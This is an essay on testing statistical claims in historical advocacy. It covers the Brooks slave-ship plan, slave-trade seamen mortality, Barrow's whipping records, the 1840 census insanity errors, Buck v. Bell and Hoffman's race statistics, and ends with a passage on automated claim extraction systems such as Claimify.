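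In Enke's and Brenner's experiments, nobody was trying to mislead the participants. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested unravelling with real opponents. A sender saw a number from one to five and could show it or stay silent, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number. Senders earned more when the guess was high, and receivers earned more when it was accurate. In theory, only senders who saw a one should stay silent, just as only the worst planters should withhold their books.

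In practice, senders revealed high numbers and withheld low ones because they expected receivers to guess too high when a number was withheld, and on average they were right. Many receivers were not sceptical enough unless they got repeated feedback. But Enke's participants did no better after feedback on six practice tasks, so people may need a lot of feedback to improve. Readers of a campaigner's book seldom get any, because nobody tells them afterwards what the campaigner left out.

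## Instances, rates and the missing denominator

Weld promised to prove that masters "often" locked iron collars on slaves and "frequently" flogged them, but he printed individual instances. A verified instance proves only that something happened to somebody. A rate is the number of cases divided by the total they come from, and campaigners often leave out that total, the denominator.

It isn't obvious which total Weld should have compared his examples with. He printed 28 extracts about collars and chains, and there were 2.7 million slaves, or about one extract for every 96,000 slaves. That ratio is a minimum, and too low to be useful, because a master who put a collar on someone had no reason to tell a newspaper unless the person ran away. Weld could have done better by counting all the runaway notices in the newspapers in his attic, then those that mentioned irons, to find what share of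 advertised runaways wore them. That share would probably be too high for slaves in general, since masters presumably put collars on people who had already tried to escape. But readers would have known what the figure measured, and an AI with the same newspapers could calculate it today.

One instance, such as Micajah Ricks's notice about the woman he burnt, is enough to refute a flat denial. But as with the five estates, readers can infer little about a rate from even a large number of such notices unless they know how hard the campaigner searched. Later researchers have looked for a better denominator for three famous claims about slavery and the slave trade.

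### The plan of the *Brooks*

The best-known image of the slave trade is a plan of the Liverpool ship *Brooks*, with rows of captives lying side by side across its decks. Clarkson's committee published it in 1789. A naval captain named Parry had measured nine Liverpool slave ships for Parliament the year before, and the artists, who had never seen the *Brooks*, worked from his measurements. The *Brooks* was first on Parry's list, and Clarkson recalled that the committee thought it "less objectionable" to choose the first ship than any other.

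This rule protected the committee from the charge of picking the worst ship, but it did not guarantee a typical one. *Visualizing the Middle Passage* (Radburn and Eltis, 2019) compared the *Brooks* with the registers of 606 Liverpool slave ships. The median ship was 86 feet long and 24 feet wide, while the *Brooks* was nearly 100 feet long and more than 26 feet wide. On each of its earlier voyages, the *Brooks* had carried more than twice as many captives as the average British slave ship.

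The plan understated the crowding, even on the *Brooks*. It shows 470 people, but the ship had taken on 650, 619, 740 and 609 on its four previous voyages. A critic who stopped before checking these figures would wrongly conclude that the plan exaggerated.

The committee knew this but deliberately drew fewer people. In 1788 Parliament had passed Sir William Dolben's Act, which limited the number of captives a ship could carry. The committee wanted to end the trade, not regulate it, so it drew the ship roughly as the new law would let it sail. Clarkson wrote that many people who saw the plate considered "the regulation itself as perfect barbarism". A drawing of 740 people would have been more horrible, but the merchants could have replied that Parliament had already dealt with the problem.

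The number of figures differs between versions of the plan, which could make a checker suspicious. The first sketch, by the committee's Plymouth branch, shows 295 figures, or "only One to a Ton" according to its title. The London version added the platforms that carpenters built along a slave ship's sides, allowed each man a width of sixteen inches, and shows 470. pdavis.nl's *Legislation on the slave trade* reprints the legal limit as Parliament renewed it in 1789: five captives for every three tons up to 201 tons, and one for each ton above that. The *Brooks* measured 320 tons, so it could legally carry 335 + 119 = 454 captives. The London plan exceeds that limit by 16, and another version, with 451, is just within it.

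In a long text under the London plan, the committee told readers that the ship had carried 609 people on its last voyage, that each man then had ten inches instead of sixteen, and that the men lay on their sides or on each other. Modern books and museums usually reproduce the plan without this text, so many viewers probably take it for a record of an actual voyage.

Radburn and Eltis also worked out how typical the crowding in the plan was. The plan gives each captive about 7.1 square feet. On 251 voyages before 1788 the median was 6.3, and captives had more room than the plan shows on only 68 of those voyages, or 27 per cent. Perhaps a fifth of the captives on the 251 voyages had more room than the plan shows, presumably because the roomier ships carried fewer people. From 1789 to 1799 the median was 7.3, so the plan represents crowding in the regulated trade fairly but understates it for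 the earlier period.

Radburn and Eltis describe weaknesses in these figures too. The registers for Bristol and London are lost, and Liverpool's cover only 43 per cent of the port's slaving voyages from about 1782 to 1786. The surviving registers give each ship's length and breadth but not the area in which the crew kept the captives. To estimate that area, Radburn and Eltis multiplied length by breadth and added 16 per cent, the average difference in Parry's report. For the *Brooks* as drawn, this formula gives 6.5 square feet per person, whereas Parry's measurements give 7.1. The formula can be that far out for one ship, so the 27 per cent is only approximate. The comparison between 470 people and the 609 to 740 on the actual voyages doesn't depend on the formula.

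The numbers of captives came from SlaveVoyages, a database of individual slaving voyages that probably includes more than 95 per cent of those that left British ports. A checker can use it to see where any one ship falls in the range. Clarkson's committee had no comparable record. But a nearly complete list of voyages can still contain bad measurements. Researchers have usually measured crowding by dividing the number of captives by the ship's tonnage, and owners manipulated tonnages to save on customs fees. In *Ship Crowding and Slave Mortality*, Solar and Duquette found the database's tonnages deeply flawed. Using corrected figures, they found that crowding raised the death rate among captives only on British ships before Dolben's Act.

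Radburn and Eltis prefer a painting of a French ship, the *Marie-Séraphique*, probably by two of its officers. It shows 307 captives on a voyage of 1769–70, pressed together on their sides, with about 6.2 square feet each, very close to the Liverpool median. But that voyage was the roomiest of the ship's six, and on the last one each captive had about 4.5 square feet. Someone who took even this more accurate picture as typical of the ship would overestimate how much space its captives usually had.

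### How many seamen died, and why

Clarkson took more care over denominators when he counted dead sailors. *An Essay on the Impolicy of the African Slave Trade* answers the claim that the trade was a nursery for seamen by listing the last 88 slave ships to return to Liverpool by September 1787. Of the 3,082 seamen they had employed, 631 had died, more than a fifth. Clarkson explained that he listed so many ships in order to include large and small ones and every part of the coast, and because "it is from a number only" that anyone can draw an inference. Taking the most recent ships in an unbroken series also left him little opportunity to choose which ones to count.

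He then compared 24 slave ships from Bristol with 24 ships in each of five other trades. Some ships had larger crews or made longer voyages, so he adjusted the figures to show how many of 910 men would die in a year.

| Trade | Deaths on 24 ships | Deaths among 910 men in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Slave trade (Bristol) | 216 | more than 200 |
| East Indies | 201 | 37 |
| West Indies | 6 | 21 |
| St Petersburg | 2 | 10 |
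| Newfoundland | 2 | 10 |
| Greenland | 5 | 9 |

In the first column, the East India trade looks almost as deadly as the slave trade, but it was less than a fifth as deadly after Clarkson adjusted for crews and time. He made this adjustment even though it weakened his most striking comparison. The slave ships had 36 times as many deaths as the West India ships before the adjustment, but only about ten times as many after it.

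He didn't print the calculation ("I will not trouble the reader to follow me"), so readers had to trust his arithmetic or go back to the rolls. The last three rows are based on a handful of deaths, and one more or fewer would change them a good deal. However, the Privy Council committee published his Bristol table in its 1789 report, according to Discovering Bristol's *crew deaths on Bristol slave ships*.

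Clarkson's boldest claim is much weaker. He wrote that the slave trade destroyed more seamen in one year than all Britain's other trades did in two. For 1786 he put the losses at 1,950 in the slave trade and no more than 900 in all the others. But only about 1,130 of the 1,950 were on the ships' lists of the dead. After allowing for men who found other berths or joined the navy, he added about 500 who had left their ships in the West Indies and whom he assumed lost. The rest, about three men per ship, had come home and then died, gone blind, become unfit or given up the sea in disgust. He did not show that he had counted the other trades' losses as generously. On recorded deaths alone, the slave trade still lost more men in a year than his figure for all the other trades, but not more than twice that figure.

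We can check Clarkson's death rate against records he played no part in making. Dolben's Act required every slave ship to carry a surgeon who kept a journal of deaths and their causes. Steckel and Jensen (1985), in *Determinants of Slave and Crew Mortality in the Atlantic Slave Trade*, analysed 92 of these journals from 1792 to 1796 and found that crews died at 230 per thousand a year. Clarkson's figure of 200 out of 910 is 220 per thousand. Western Europeans aged 10 to 34 probably died at about 10 per thousand a year.

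The agreement is looser than it looks, because the journals cover only the stay on the African coast and the crossing to the West Indies, while Clarkson's rolls also covered the outward and homeward passages, which were probably safer. Measured over the same stages, his ships might well have had a higher rate than those in the journals. Steckel and Jensen also had to estimate the crew size of 47 ships from their tonnage. French crews seem to have done better. Robert Stein's *Mortality in the Eighteenth-Century French Slave Trade* (1980) reports that nearly 8 per cent of crews from Nantes died on the coast and 5 per cent at sea. These are shares per voyage, so they should be compared with Clarkson's fifth of each Liverpool crew rather than with a yearly rate, though the periods differ because Stein's figures cover a whole century.

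Clarkson's claims about causes were less well supported. He blamed long trips in open boats, the climate, revolts, infections caught from the captives, cruelty, hunger and thirst, sleeping on the open deck, and months of salt food. Steckel and Jensen attribute more than 60 per cent of the crews' deaths to fevers, most of which they think were malaria. Clarkson suspected the cold night dews, but the boat trips he blamed did expose men to mosquitoes. Revolts caused about 1 per cent of the deaths and scurvy 2 per cent. Clarkson may have been right that seamen caught infections from the captives. Gut diseases caused 16 per cent of the seamen's deaths, and during the crossing these deaths were somewhat more likely in the week after a captive had died of the same kind of disease, though the statistical evidence for this is marginal.

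The journals are poor evidence about cruelty because the surgeon who recorded causes of death served under the captain. If a captain flogged a man with a fever and the man died, the surgeon could truthfully write "fever".

Clarkson found a good test in ten ships that had gone to the same coast for wood instead of slaves. Of their 164 men, 20 died, about an eighth, compared with nearly a quarter on slave ships from the same port. The wood ships had also spent longer on the coast, ten months on average against less than seven, so their crews should have died at a higher rate if the coast alone had been responsible. However, ten ships is a small sample, and seven of the 20 deaths were on one of them. The slave ships also went on to the West Indies, where sailors could catch other fevers.

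Clarkson seems to have had the death rate about right but some of the causes wrong. The mistake about causes hardly matters for the argument about the nursery, because a trade that kills a fifth of its sailors isn't training them for the navy, whatever they die of. It matters more for his proposal that Britain trade with Africa in wood, dyes and spices. By his own figures, an eighth of the wood ships' men had died, a far heavier loss than in the East India trade. He answered by predicting that voyages would be shorter and that farming would drain the swamps and make the climate healthy, but no muster roll could support those predictions.

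A defender of the trade could have used another figure from the same journals, the captives' death rate of 83 per thousand a year, which was little more than a third of the crews' rate. But most captives had probably survived malaria in childhood and had some immunity, which few of the sailors had, so the lower rate does not show that captains looked after captives better than they looked after sailors. The captives' rate was still about eight times that of Europeans of similar age at home.

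### Whippings on Barrow's plantation

In *Time on the Cross* (1974), the economic historians Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman tried to measure how often masters whipped their slaves, and argued that earlier writers had exaggerated the use of the whip. Weiss, in a review essay of the same name, recalls that *Newsweek*, *Time* and the *Washington Post* all reviewed the book, which almost never happens to a work of economic history.

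Fogel and Engerman's evidence on whipping was the diary of Bennet Barrow, a Louisiana cotton planter who noted 160 whippings over 23 months in 1840 and 1841. They calculated that the average hand received 0.7 whippings a year. According to a San José State University page on the dispute, they took the number of slaves from an inventory of Barrow's estate made when he died in 1854, which listed 200 people, of whom about 120 worked. But William Scarborough, of the University of Southern Mississippi, found that the 1840 census, which is notorious for its false insanity rates, recorded only 129 slaves on the plantation.

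If the same proportion worked, there were about 77 field hands and the average was 1.03 whippings a year. Minding the Campus' *Slavery Revisited* (2024) gives the critics' figure as 1.1, probably because one calculation uses 24 months and the other 23. Either way, Fogel and Engerman divided whippings from 1840 and 1841 by the larger workforce of 1854, which made their rate about a third too low.

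The labour historian Herbert Gutman attacked the whole book in *Slavery and the Numbers Game* (reissued 2003). He preferred to measure the time between whippings instead. On average, Barrow whipped somebody every 4.56 days.

All these figures describe the same 160 whippings, and we can produce others. Macmillan's *Making Historical Arguments*, a textbook exercise, reports that Barrow whipped 60 of his 77 field slaves at least once in the 23 months, and that most of the other 17 were children or pregnant women. At 1.03 a year, someone who worked in his fields for forty years could expect about 41 whippings. The same record can suggest occasional punishment or a reign of terror, depending on whether a writer reports "0.7 a year" or "every four and a half days".

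The yearly average measures how often a typical field hand was whipped. The interval between whippings reflects how often people on the plantation saw or heard about one, and Macmillan notes that planters such as Barrow whipped in public and made the others watch. But the interval also depends on the size of the plantation. A farm with eight hands and the same yearly average would go about six weeks between whippings, even though each hand was whipped just as often. The average is therefore the right measure for comparing plantations, but understanding what it was like to live on Barrow's requires both.

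Neither figure measures severity. Some planters allowed their overseers fifteen lashes and others a hundred, but either counts as one whipping. Barrow also jailed people, chained them, set dogs on them and held their heads under water, none of which is included in a count of whippings.

The San José State University page concludes that whippings "were not a frequent occurence for the average slave" on either figure. Gutman clearly disagreed, so the dispute is partly about what "frequent" means, as it was with Weld's "often".

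The accounts of the diary don't agree on how many people Barrow whipped. San José State University says 110 different slaves. If that figure and Macmillan's count of 60 field hands are both right, Barrow whipped at least 50 of the 52 people who did not work in the fields, including small children. That seems unlikely, so a checker would have to consult the diary.

A correct figure for Barrow would still describe only one planter. The Spectator (1974) made this objection, and the review *Slavery in a New Light* called Barrow "a very special sort of a planter". Macmillan says that nobody knows whether other planters whipped as often. Barrow did not think himself cruel, and he was appalled by a neighbour who had castrated three slaves. Planters who kept such careful records may have been stricter or milder than most. In the 1930s a government programme interviewed more than 2,300 former slaves,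 a much broader sample, and many of them remembered beatings. But they could seldom have given a count, and nearly all must have been young when slavery ended in 1865.

### Questions to ask about a sample

Anyone checking a rate, or an instance that an advocate presents as typical, can start with these questions:

- What is the total, and does it come from the same place and time as the cases?
- Who chose the cases, and did they choose before or after seeing what the cases showed?
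- Which cases had no chance of getting in? Radburn and Eltis give the average height of the slave deck on twenty ships, mostly from the illegal trade after 1807, as 3 feet 7 inches. They warn that observers were more likely to write down extreme cases, most of them low.
- Did anyone gain by recording a particular number? Under Dolben's Act a captain earned £100 and his surgeon £50 if no more than 2 per cent of the captives died, and half as much if no more than 3 per cent did. Steckel and Jensen found voyages clustered at or just below both limits, so some surgeons may have left out deaths. The Act offered no such bonus for keeping sailors alive, which is a reason to trust the figures for crews more.
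- What has the researcher estimated rather than counted, and how much would the answer change if the estimate were wrong?
- If there is a comparison, did the researcher count both groups in the same way and over the same length of time?
- Would another reasonable unit give a different impression? If so, the checker should report both, with the number of cases and the total, so that readers can work out a third for themselves.

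## False facts in arguments for slavery and eugenics

Fogel and Engerman divided a sound count of whippings by the wrong total. In the 1840s, defenders of slavery argued from the 1840 United States census that freedom drove Black people mad. The census was the first to count people classed as "insane and idiots", and that count was badly wrong, though the population totals were roughly right.

Federal marshals and their assistants had gone from house to house collecting the figures. They had no precise definition of either word, as Becky Little notes in an article for History.com. The printed totals gave these rates for the two conditions together:

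| | White people | Black people |
|---|---|---|
| Free states | 1 in 995 | 1 in 144 |
| Slave states | 1 in 945 | 1 in 1,558 |

Better record-keeping in the North could not easily explain the difference, because the rate among white people was nearly the same in both regions. In June 1843 the *Southern Literary Messenger*, a Richmond magazine, predicted that general emancipation would "eventually prove fatal to the emancipated race", according to the Library of Virginia (2020).

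By April 1844 Calhoun was secretary of state and had just signed a treaty to annex Texas, where Britain wanted slavery abolished. In his *Letter to Richard Pakenham* (1844), he told the British minister that the census showed free Black people sinking into vice and poverty, with deafness, blindness, insanity and idiocy "to a degree without example". He concluded that it would be neither humane nor wise for the slave states to change their policy.

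Calhoun's conclusion relied on two factual premises, that the table's count was right and that freedom caused the madness, and on the moral premise that madness among free people could justify keeping others as property. The man who did most to discredit the argument challenged only the count.

### Checking the census against itself

Edward Jarvis, a physician in Dorchester, Massachusetts, at first believed the figures. In September 1842, he suggested in a Boston medical journal that slavery spared people some of the anxieties of a free life. He published a correction two months later and a full check of the figures, *Insanity among the Coloured Population of the Free States*, in January 1844. He declined to argue with theories about slavery and madness because he thought he could show that the facts behind them were untrue.

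Jarvis traced the census totals back to individual towns. For each town, he compared the number of Black residents with the number of insane Black residents, which the census printed in a separate set of columns.

| Town | Black residents | Insane Black residents |
|---|---|---|
| Scarborough, Maine | 0 | 6 |
| Washington, Pickaway County, Ohio | 0 | 7 |
| Shelby, New York | 1 | 7 |
| Plympton, Massachusetts | 2 | 4 |
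| Worcester, Massachusetts | 151 | 133 |

The first four rows are impossible. The Act of Congress that ordered the census required the marshals to pick out the insane from among the people they had already counted, so no town could have more insane Black residents than Black residents. Anyone who distrusted Jarvis as a Northerner could repeat this test using only the printed volume, and a program could now run it on every town in the country. *Jarvis on Insanity*, a review in a medical journal in Louisville, in the slave state of Kentucky, accepted his findings completely. It was printed in February 1844, two months before Calhoun wrote to Pakenham.

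Worcester passes this test, since 133 is less than 151. But the census also recorded that 36 of the 151 were under ten, which left 115 older people, so at least 18 of the 133 recorded as insane would have had to be under ten. Jarvis didn't need this argument because he knew that the 133 were white patients at the state lunatic hospital in Worcester. Removing them reduced the count for Massachusetts from 200 to 67, and the rate from 1 in 43 to 1 in 129.

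James McCune Smith, a Black physician in New York, calculated how many cases such corrections would remove. In May 1844 he drafted a memorial to the Senate for a mass meeting of Black New Yorkers, reprinted as *Protest Against Racism*. He listed 115 towns in the free states that were recorded as having no Black residents but a total of 186 insane Black people. Across all the towns with more insane Black people recorded than Black residents, the excess was 213. Adding the 133 from Worcester brought the total to 346 false cases out of about 1,200.

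Subtracting the impossible entries still left the free states with a rate of about 1 in 200, nearly eight times that of the slave states. But checking the census against itself finds only errors that produce an impossible result. If a marshal wrote two white patients into the Black column in a town with fifty Black residents, the entry would look ordinary. Smith therefore looked for records outside the census. The physician of Maine's asylum told him that the state had fewer than five insane Black people, where the census had 94. New York's asylum on Blackwell's Island held 17, about one for every thousand Black residents of the county. That figure is a minimum, because an asylum count misses anyone kept at home, but the count would have had to miss about four in five insane Black residents for the true rate to reach 1 in 200.

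### Where the errors came from

In December 1844 the Senate received a memorial from the American Statistical Association, written by Jarvis and two colleagues, who had read the marshals' original returns for Massachusetts in a Boston clerk's office. The deputy marshal for Worcester had listed 133 Black pauper lunatics in the household of Samuel Woodward, the hospital's superintendent, on one page and no Black people in the same household on another. At Pepperell the marshal correctly listed fifteen white people as insane, but a clerk who condensed the return recorded all fifteen as Black. The printed edition listed them as white again.

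The best outside evidence came from the Massachusetts Medical Society. Its members asked at almost every Massachusetts house where the census had listed a Black person as insane, blind, or deaf and dumb. Nearly all the householders said no such person lived there. In most cases there was a white person with the condition, whom the marshal had not reported.

So the errors were mostly white patients recorded in the wrong column. According to the American Statistical Association's magazine, this distorted only one of the four rates because a few extra cases can greatly raise the rate in a small population but hardly change it in a large one, such as the South's slaves.

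We can estimate how careless the marshals and clerks would have had to be. Suppose that about 1 in 900 people in the free states were insane, whether Black or white, and that the census put one in ten insane people of either race in the wrong column. It would have counted about 1,000 insane white people as Black, and about 19 insane Black people as white. These errors alone would have produced a Black insanity rate close to 1 in 144. In the slave states, the same error rate would have raised the Black rate only from about 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 1,558.

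The Association found the same kind of contradiction in parts of the census unrelated to race. The census listed 25 pupils in the public schools of Gorham, Maine, but 1,160 pupils attending those schools at public expense. One volume listed 15,210 miners in the country and another listed 47,558. The Association concluded in its memorial that no census would have been better than this one.

### What the State Department did

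Calhoun at first replied that nobody had found any "gross or material errors". Former president John Quincy Adams kept raising the subject in the House of Representatives, and in July 1844 Calhoun hired William Weaver to investigate. Weaver had supervised the census himself, and he owned slaves in Virginia.

In his January 1845 report, Weaver showed that Jarvis had misread the figures for 11 of the 79 impossible places. Weaver conceded the mistake at Worcester and suggested that most of the other insane people were probably "wanderers and vagrants" who lived nowhere in particular. This explanation fails because a marshal who counted a vagrant as insane should also have counted him as an inhabitant.

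Weaver's other defence, that errors were equally likely in both directions and would roughly cancel out, sounds more reasonable but fails because the free states had more than fifty white people for every Black one. At the same error rate, far more white patients ended up in the Black column than the reverse.

When the compilers noticed that tanneries in seven Southern counties had tanned very few hides, they guessed that the marshals had included small plantation vats, so they left these out of the national total. They made no similar correction to the count of the insane. The *Charleston Mercury* announced that Weaver had "utterly demolished" the critics, and the government never revised the figures. *Statistical Reforms Accelerated by Sixth Census Errors* (1973) credits the scandal with pushing the government towards modern methods, and Jarvis helped plan the 1850 census.

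Stowe later wrote that someone had "boldly, grossly, and perseveringly falsified" the document. "Perseveringly" is a fair description of Calhoun and Weaver. But the Worcester mistake began with a deputy marshal in Massachusetts who had no obvious reason to help slavery, and the U.S. Census Bureau's *William Augustus Weaver* blames the form Weaver designed, which crammed 80 columns onto two sides. The same page wrongly says Calhoun took office at Andrew Jackson's inauguration in 1841, four years after Jackson left the presidency. The evidence suggests that the count went wrong through confusion and that its defenders were then dishonest or stubborn.

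### How the false count survived

Some people kept using the figures after hearing of the errors. In *Observations on Insanity, and Its Treatment in Private Practice* (1846), John Evans, a medical professor in Chicago, removed only the 133 from Worcester and got 1 in 163 for the free states and 1 in 1,557 for the slave states. This correction seems to have reassured him about the rest of the census, which he decided was still good enough for "general results".

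Evans also noticed that the Black rate rose fairly steadily from Louisiana, at 1 in 4,310, to Maine, at 1 in 14, and he suspected that climate was the cause. White patients wrongly counted as Black would produce much the same pattern, because Black populations were generally smaller further north, so each error raised the rate more.

The 1850 census should have settled the matter. *Ratio of Deaths, Insanity, Blindness, Etc.* (1853) reported from it one insane person for every 1,280 white people and one for every 1,338 free Black people. Including those classed as "idiots" changes the figures to about 1 in 660 and 1 in 570, still a far smaller gap than in 1840. Yet in January 1857 a medical journal printed *Black and White Insanity*, which repeated the old figure of 1 in 14 for Maine and claimed that Northern Black people went mad from worrying about how to make a living. A French work on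 medical statistics published the same year also used the old figures, which it took from an Alabama doctor. *Statistics of Insanity in the United States* tried to correct that work with the 1850 census.

Defenders of slavery could still use the new census, which listed only 291 of some 3.2 million slaves as insane, or about 1 in 11,000. Jarvis's test can't show that this figure is wrong, because a low count isn't impossible. There are good reasons to doubt it, though they don't supply the correct figure. Marshals got their information about slaves from the owners, who may not have known or cared which slaves were ill, and few slaves can have reached a public asylum, where an outsider would have counted them. Jarvis and Smith had refuted the high rate among free Black people, but they had not established the rate among slaves.

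### Three generations

Eugenics was a movement to improve human heredity by controlling who had children. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the US Supreme Court upheld, by eight votes to one, a Virginia law that let the state sterilise inmates of its institutions whom officials considered hereditarily unfit. The case concerned Carrie Buck, a 20-year-old inmate whose mother, Emma, was in the same institution. Carrie also had a small daughter, Vivian. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that "three generations of imbeciles are enough."

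"Imbecile" was then a technical term for an adult with a mental age of three to seven. The institution's own test gave Carrie a mental age of nine, which put her in the milder grade of "moron". Holmes's description of her as an imbecile therefore contradicted the evidence in the case, much as the 1840 census contradicted itself. Correcting the error would not have prevented her sterilization, because the law covered every grade.

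The classification was wrong in a more serious way too. The legal historian Paul Lombardo found school records in which a teacher had rated Carrie "very good" for conduct and lessons and recommended her for promotion. Her foster parents had taken her out of school to do housework, and sent her to the institution after she became pregnant. She later said that their nephew had raped her. Officials had treated the pregnancy as a sign of feeble-mindedness.

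The evidence about Vivian was a social worker's impression that the baby, then about seven months old, was "not quite normal", and a eugenics researcher's opinion that she was below average. In *Carrie Buck's Daughter* (1984), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould published her marks from a Charlottesville primary school. She got mostly Cs in her first term and mostly Bs in her second, and made the honour roll in April 1931. She later failed mathematics and spelling and had to repeat a term. She died at eight. Her ordinary school record refutes the claim that she was an imbecile.

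Vivian was three in 1927 and had no marks yet, so the right verdict on her at that time was "not enough evidence". But Carrie's records already existed, and her lawyer could have found them. He called no witnesses. He had been a director of the institution that wanted to sterilise her, so although the case formally had two sides, nobody in the courtroom was really trying to prove the state wrong.

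Even if the records had confirmed all three diagnoses, they would not have shown that the condition was inherited, since Emma was poor and Carrie grew up in a foster home that ended her schooling early. To separate heredity from upbringing, someone would have needed to compare many families, including children raised apart from their parents. Clearing Carrie would not have ended the policy either, because Virginia could have brought a case about another inmate. American states went on to sterilise more than 60,000 people under such laws.

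### True death rates and a false cause

In January 1884, a journal article, *Remarkable Facts Relating to Insanity in the United States*, revived the argument about freedom and madness with figures from the 1880 census. It reported one insane person for every 540 Black people in the North and one for every 1,235 in the South. The writer took this as proof from nature that the abolitionists were wrong. But slavery had ended fifteen years before that census, and Black people were legally free in both regions, so freedom could not explain the difference. The figures might be quite accurate, but the difference could have other explanations. The North had more asylums, where enumerators could easily find patients, and perhaps proportionally fewer Black children, who seldom became insane.

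Frederick Hoffman, a statistician at the Prudential Insurance Company, made a much more formidable case of this kind in *Race Traits and Tendencies of the American Negro* (1896). He collected death rates from many cities, where Black residents were dying at far higher rates than white residents, especially from tuberculosis and pneumonia. He attributed the difference to inherited racial traits rather than living conditions, and concluded that Black Americans were likely to die out. He assured readers that he had no personal bias because he was German by birth.

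Kelly Miller, a mathematician at Howard University, replied in 1897 in a pamphlet for the American Negro Academy. He challenged the census of 1890, which Hoffman had used to show that Black population growth was failing. According to the census, the Black population grew by 35 per cent in the 1870s and only 13.5 per cent in the 1880s. A real population is unlikely to slow down so abruptly, so at least one of the counts was probably bad. (Officials already admitted that the 1870 census had missed many people in the South, which exaggerated the growth of the 1870s.)

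An undercount would also have inflated the Black death rates, by making the denominator too small, but not by enough to explain the gap with the white rates. If the census missed a tenth of a city's Black residents, their death rate would come out 11 per cent too high, but in Southern cities it was more than 50 per cent above the white rate. Miller accepted that the excess was mostly real and blamed poverty and bad living conditions.

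The sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois attacked the inference more directly in a review the same year. He pointed out that recent death rates among white people in Montreal, Naples, Madrid and several other cities were at least as high as those among Black Americans in cities. If a high death rate proved an inherited racial weakness, these white populations would have one too. The comparison shows that the death rate alone could not prove that race was the cause, though it doesn't prove that poverty was.

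Du Bois then collected better evidence for *The Philadelphia Negro* (1899). He compared districts within one city and found that Black residents of the Fifth Ward, a slum, died at more than twice the rate of those in the Thirtieth, which had decent houses and clean streets. Both groups were Black, so race could not explain the difference. Housing might not explain all of it, since sick people lose their jobs and end up in cheap rooms.

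Hoffman's own tables also contain evidence against an inherited weakness. In Charleston before the Civil War, tuberculosis killed Black and white residents at almost the same rate. By 1885–94, the Black rate was about three times the white rate. An inherited trait could hardly have changed so much in two generations. Hoffman more or less answered that slavery had kept the weakness in check, but this meant claiming that the way people lived determined whether they died, which is close to what Miller and Du Bois were saying.

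A fact-checker who looked up Hoffman's death rates would have correctly marked most of them "supported". Jarvis's methods could not have exposed Hoffman's mistake, because there were no misrecorded patients to find. To test his claim that race explained the death rates, a checker has to ask what else differed between the groups and whether the gap in death rates changed when those things did. His forecast of extinction could be checked by waiting. Between 1890 and 1920 the Black population of the United States grew from about 7.5 million to more than 10 million.

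## Extracting checkable claims by machine

Hoffman set out his death rates in tables, where a critic could look up each one. Weld packed many of his claims into long, angry sentences, which a program has to break into separate statements before it can check them. This step is called claim extraction. Researchers have developed it mostly to catch invented facts in answers written by AI systems, and campaigners' prose is probably much harder to extract claims from.

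### The steps

Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) describe Claimify, a system they built at Microsoft, in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*. It first selects sentences with checkable content and removes anything that evidence could not confirm or refute. For example, it skips the sentence "Technological progress should be inclusive." In a sentence about an explosion that spins a neutron star to "mind blowing speeds" of up to 600 rotations per second, it keeps the number and removes "mind blowing."

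The program then looks for ambiguity. Nobody can check "They will update the policy next year" without knowing who "they" are, which policy the writer means and when he wrote. If the surrounding text doesn't make this clear, Claimify leaves the sentence out instead of guessing.

Next the program splits the sentence into single claims. *Cross-lingual Biography Enrichment via Claim Extraction and Alignment* (2026) gives an example in which a sentence about Marie Curie's Nobel Prizes, for physics in 1903 and chemistry in 1911, becomes two claims. Each claim has to make sense on its own, so the program replaces "she" with "Marie Curie", a step called decontextualisation.

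At every step, the program has to keep track of who said what. Otherwise, "John highlights the importance of transparent communication" becomes the claim that transparent communication is important, an opinion of John's that a checker can't look up.

Earlier systems did only part of this. ClaimBuster (2017) picked out sentences it rated worth checking, based partly on how much they mattered to the public. FActScore (2023) split AI-written biographies into short "atomic" facts. *VERISCORE* (2024) points out that FActScore left pronouns in place, producing claims such as "His notable film credits include The Game", and that it extracted everything, checkable or not. SAFE (2024) rewrote vague references and then discarded claims it classified as irrelevant, but it also discarded some checkable ones. The VeriScore system is designed to extract only verifiable claims.

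### Claimify's scores

Claimify uses separate prompts to select sentences, resolve ambiguity and split sentences into claims. It runs each of the first two prompts three times and continues only if at least two outputs mark the sentence as usable. It treats an ambiguity as resolvable if a group of readers would probably agree on one reading. It rejected a sentence that began "According to CNN", praised solar power and ended by predicting that solar could dominate the American grid within ten years, partly because the prediction could have been either CNN's or the writer's. Claimify puts square brackets around anything it adds that the text only implies, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]".

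Metropolitansky and Larson scored extraction on three qualities, including faithfulness and coverage. A claim is faithful if it must be true whenever the source text is true. Coverage is good if the claims capture everything checkable and leave out the rest. For example, a program should extract both numbers from "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes" but leave out "iconic".

The remaining quality is independence from context. Suppose a program extracts "John Smith supports government regulations" from a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles. A search might find that Smith opposes regulating AI, and the checker would wrongly call the claim false. To measure this independence, Metropolitansky and Larson had a model write a second version of each claim that included all the available context, searched for evidence on both versions and compared the results.

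The comparison covered Claimify, VeriScore, SAFE and DnD, which splits and rewrites sentences in a single prompt. All four used OpenAI's GPT-4o to extract claims from 396 answers by Microsoft's Copilot. The context scores below use Google searches.

| Method | Claims faithful to the text | Checkable elements captured | Uncheckable elements kept out | Claims with enough context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
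| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% | 80.6% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% | 78.3% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% | 78.2% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% | 78.4% |

VeriScore missed nearly half of the checkable material. SAFE and DnD captured most of it but also included most of the opinions, so using them on a campaigner's book would mean sending moral judgements to a fact-checker. Only Claimify did well at both capturing checkable material and excluding opinions.

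It scores lowest on context. About 11.5 per cent of its claims got a different verdict from their fuller versions. For another 7.9 per cent, both versions were supported, but the evidence for the short version did not support the fuller one. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example "Miller has been described as an architect", taken from a sentence calling him the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies. A checker could confirm the short claim with evidence about a different Miller, who designs buildings.

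GPT-4o also did most of the scoring, though it agreed with human labels on 75 of the 80 claims in a spot check for faithfulness. The coverage figures exclude sentences that Claimify rejected as ambiguous. Leaving aside fragments and similar cases, these were only about one sentence in a hundred, but the share may be higher in text like Weld's, because Copilot writes more plainly than he did. Metropolitansky and Larson did not test Claimify on political speeches, but they suggest that others do so.

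### Two systems from 2026

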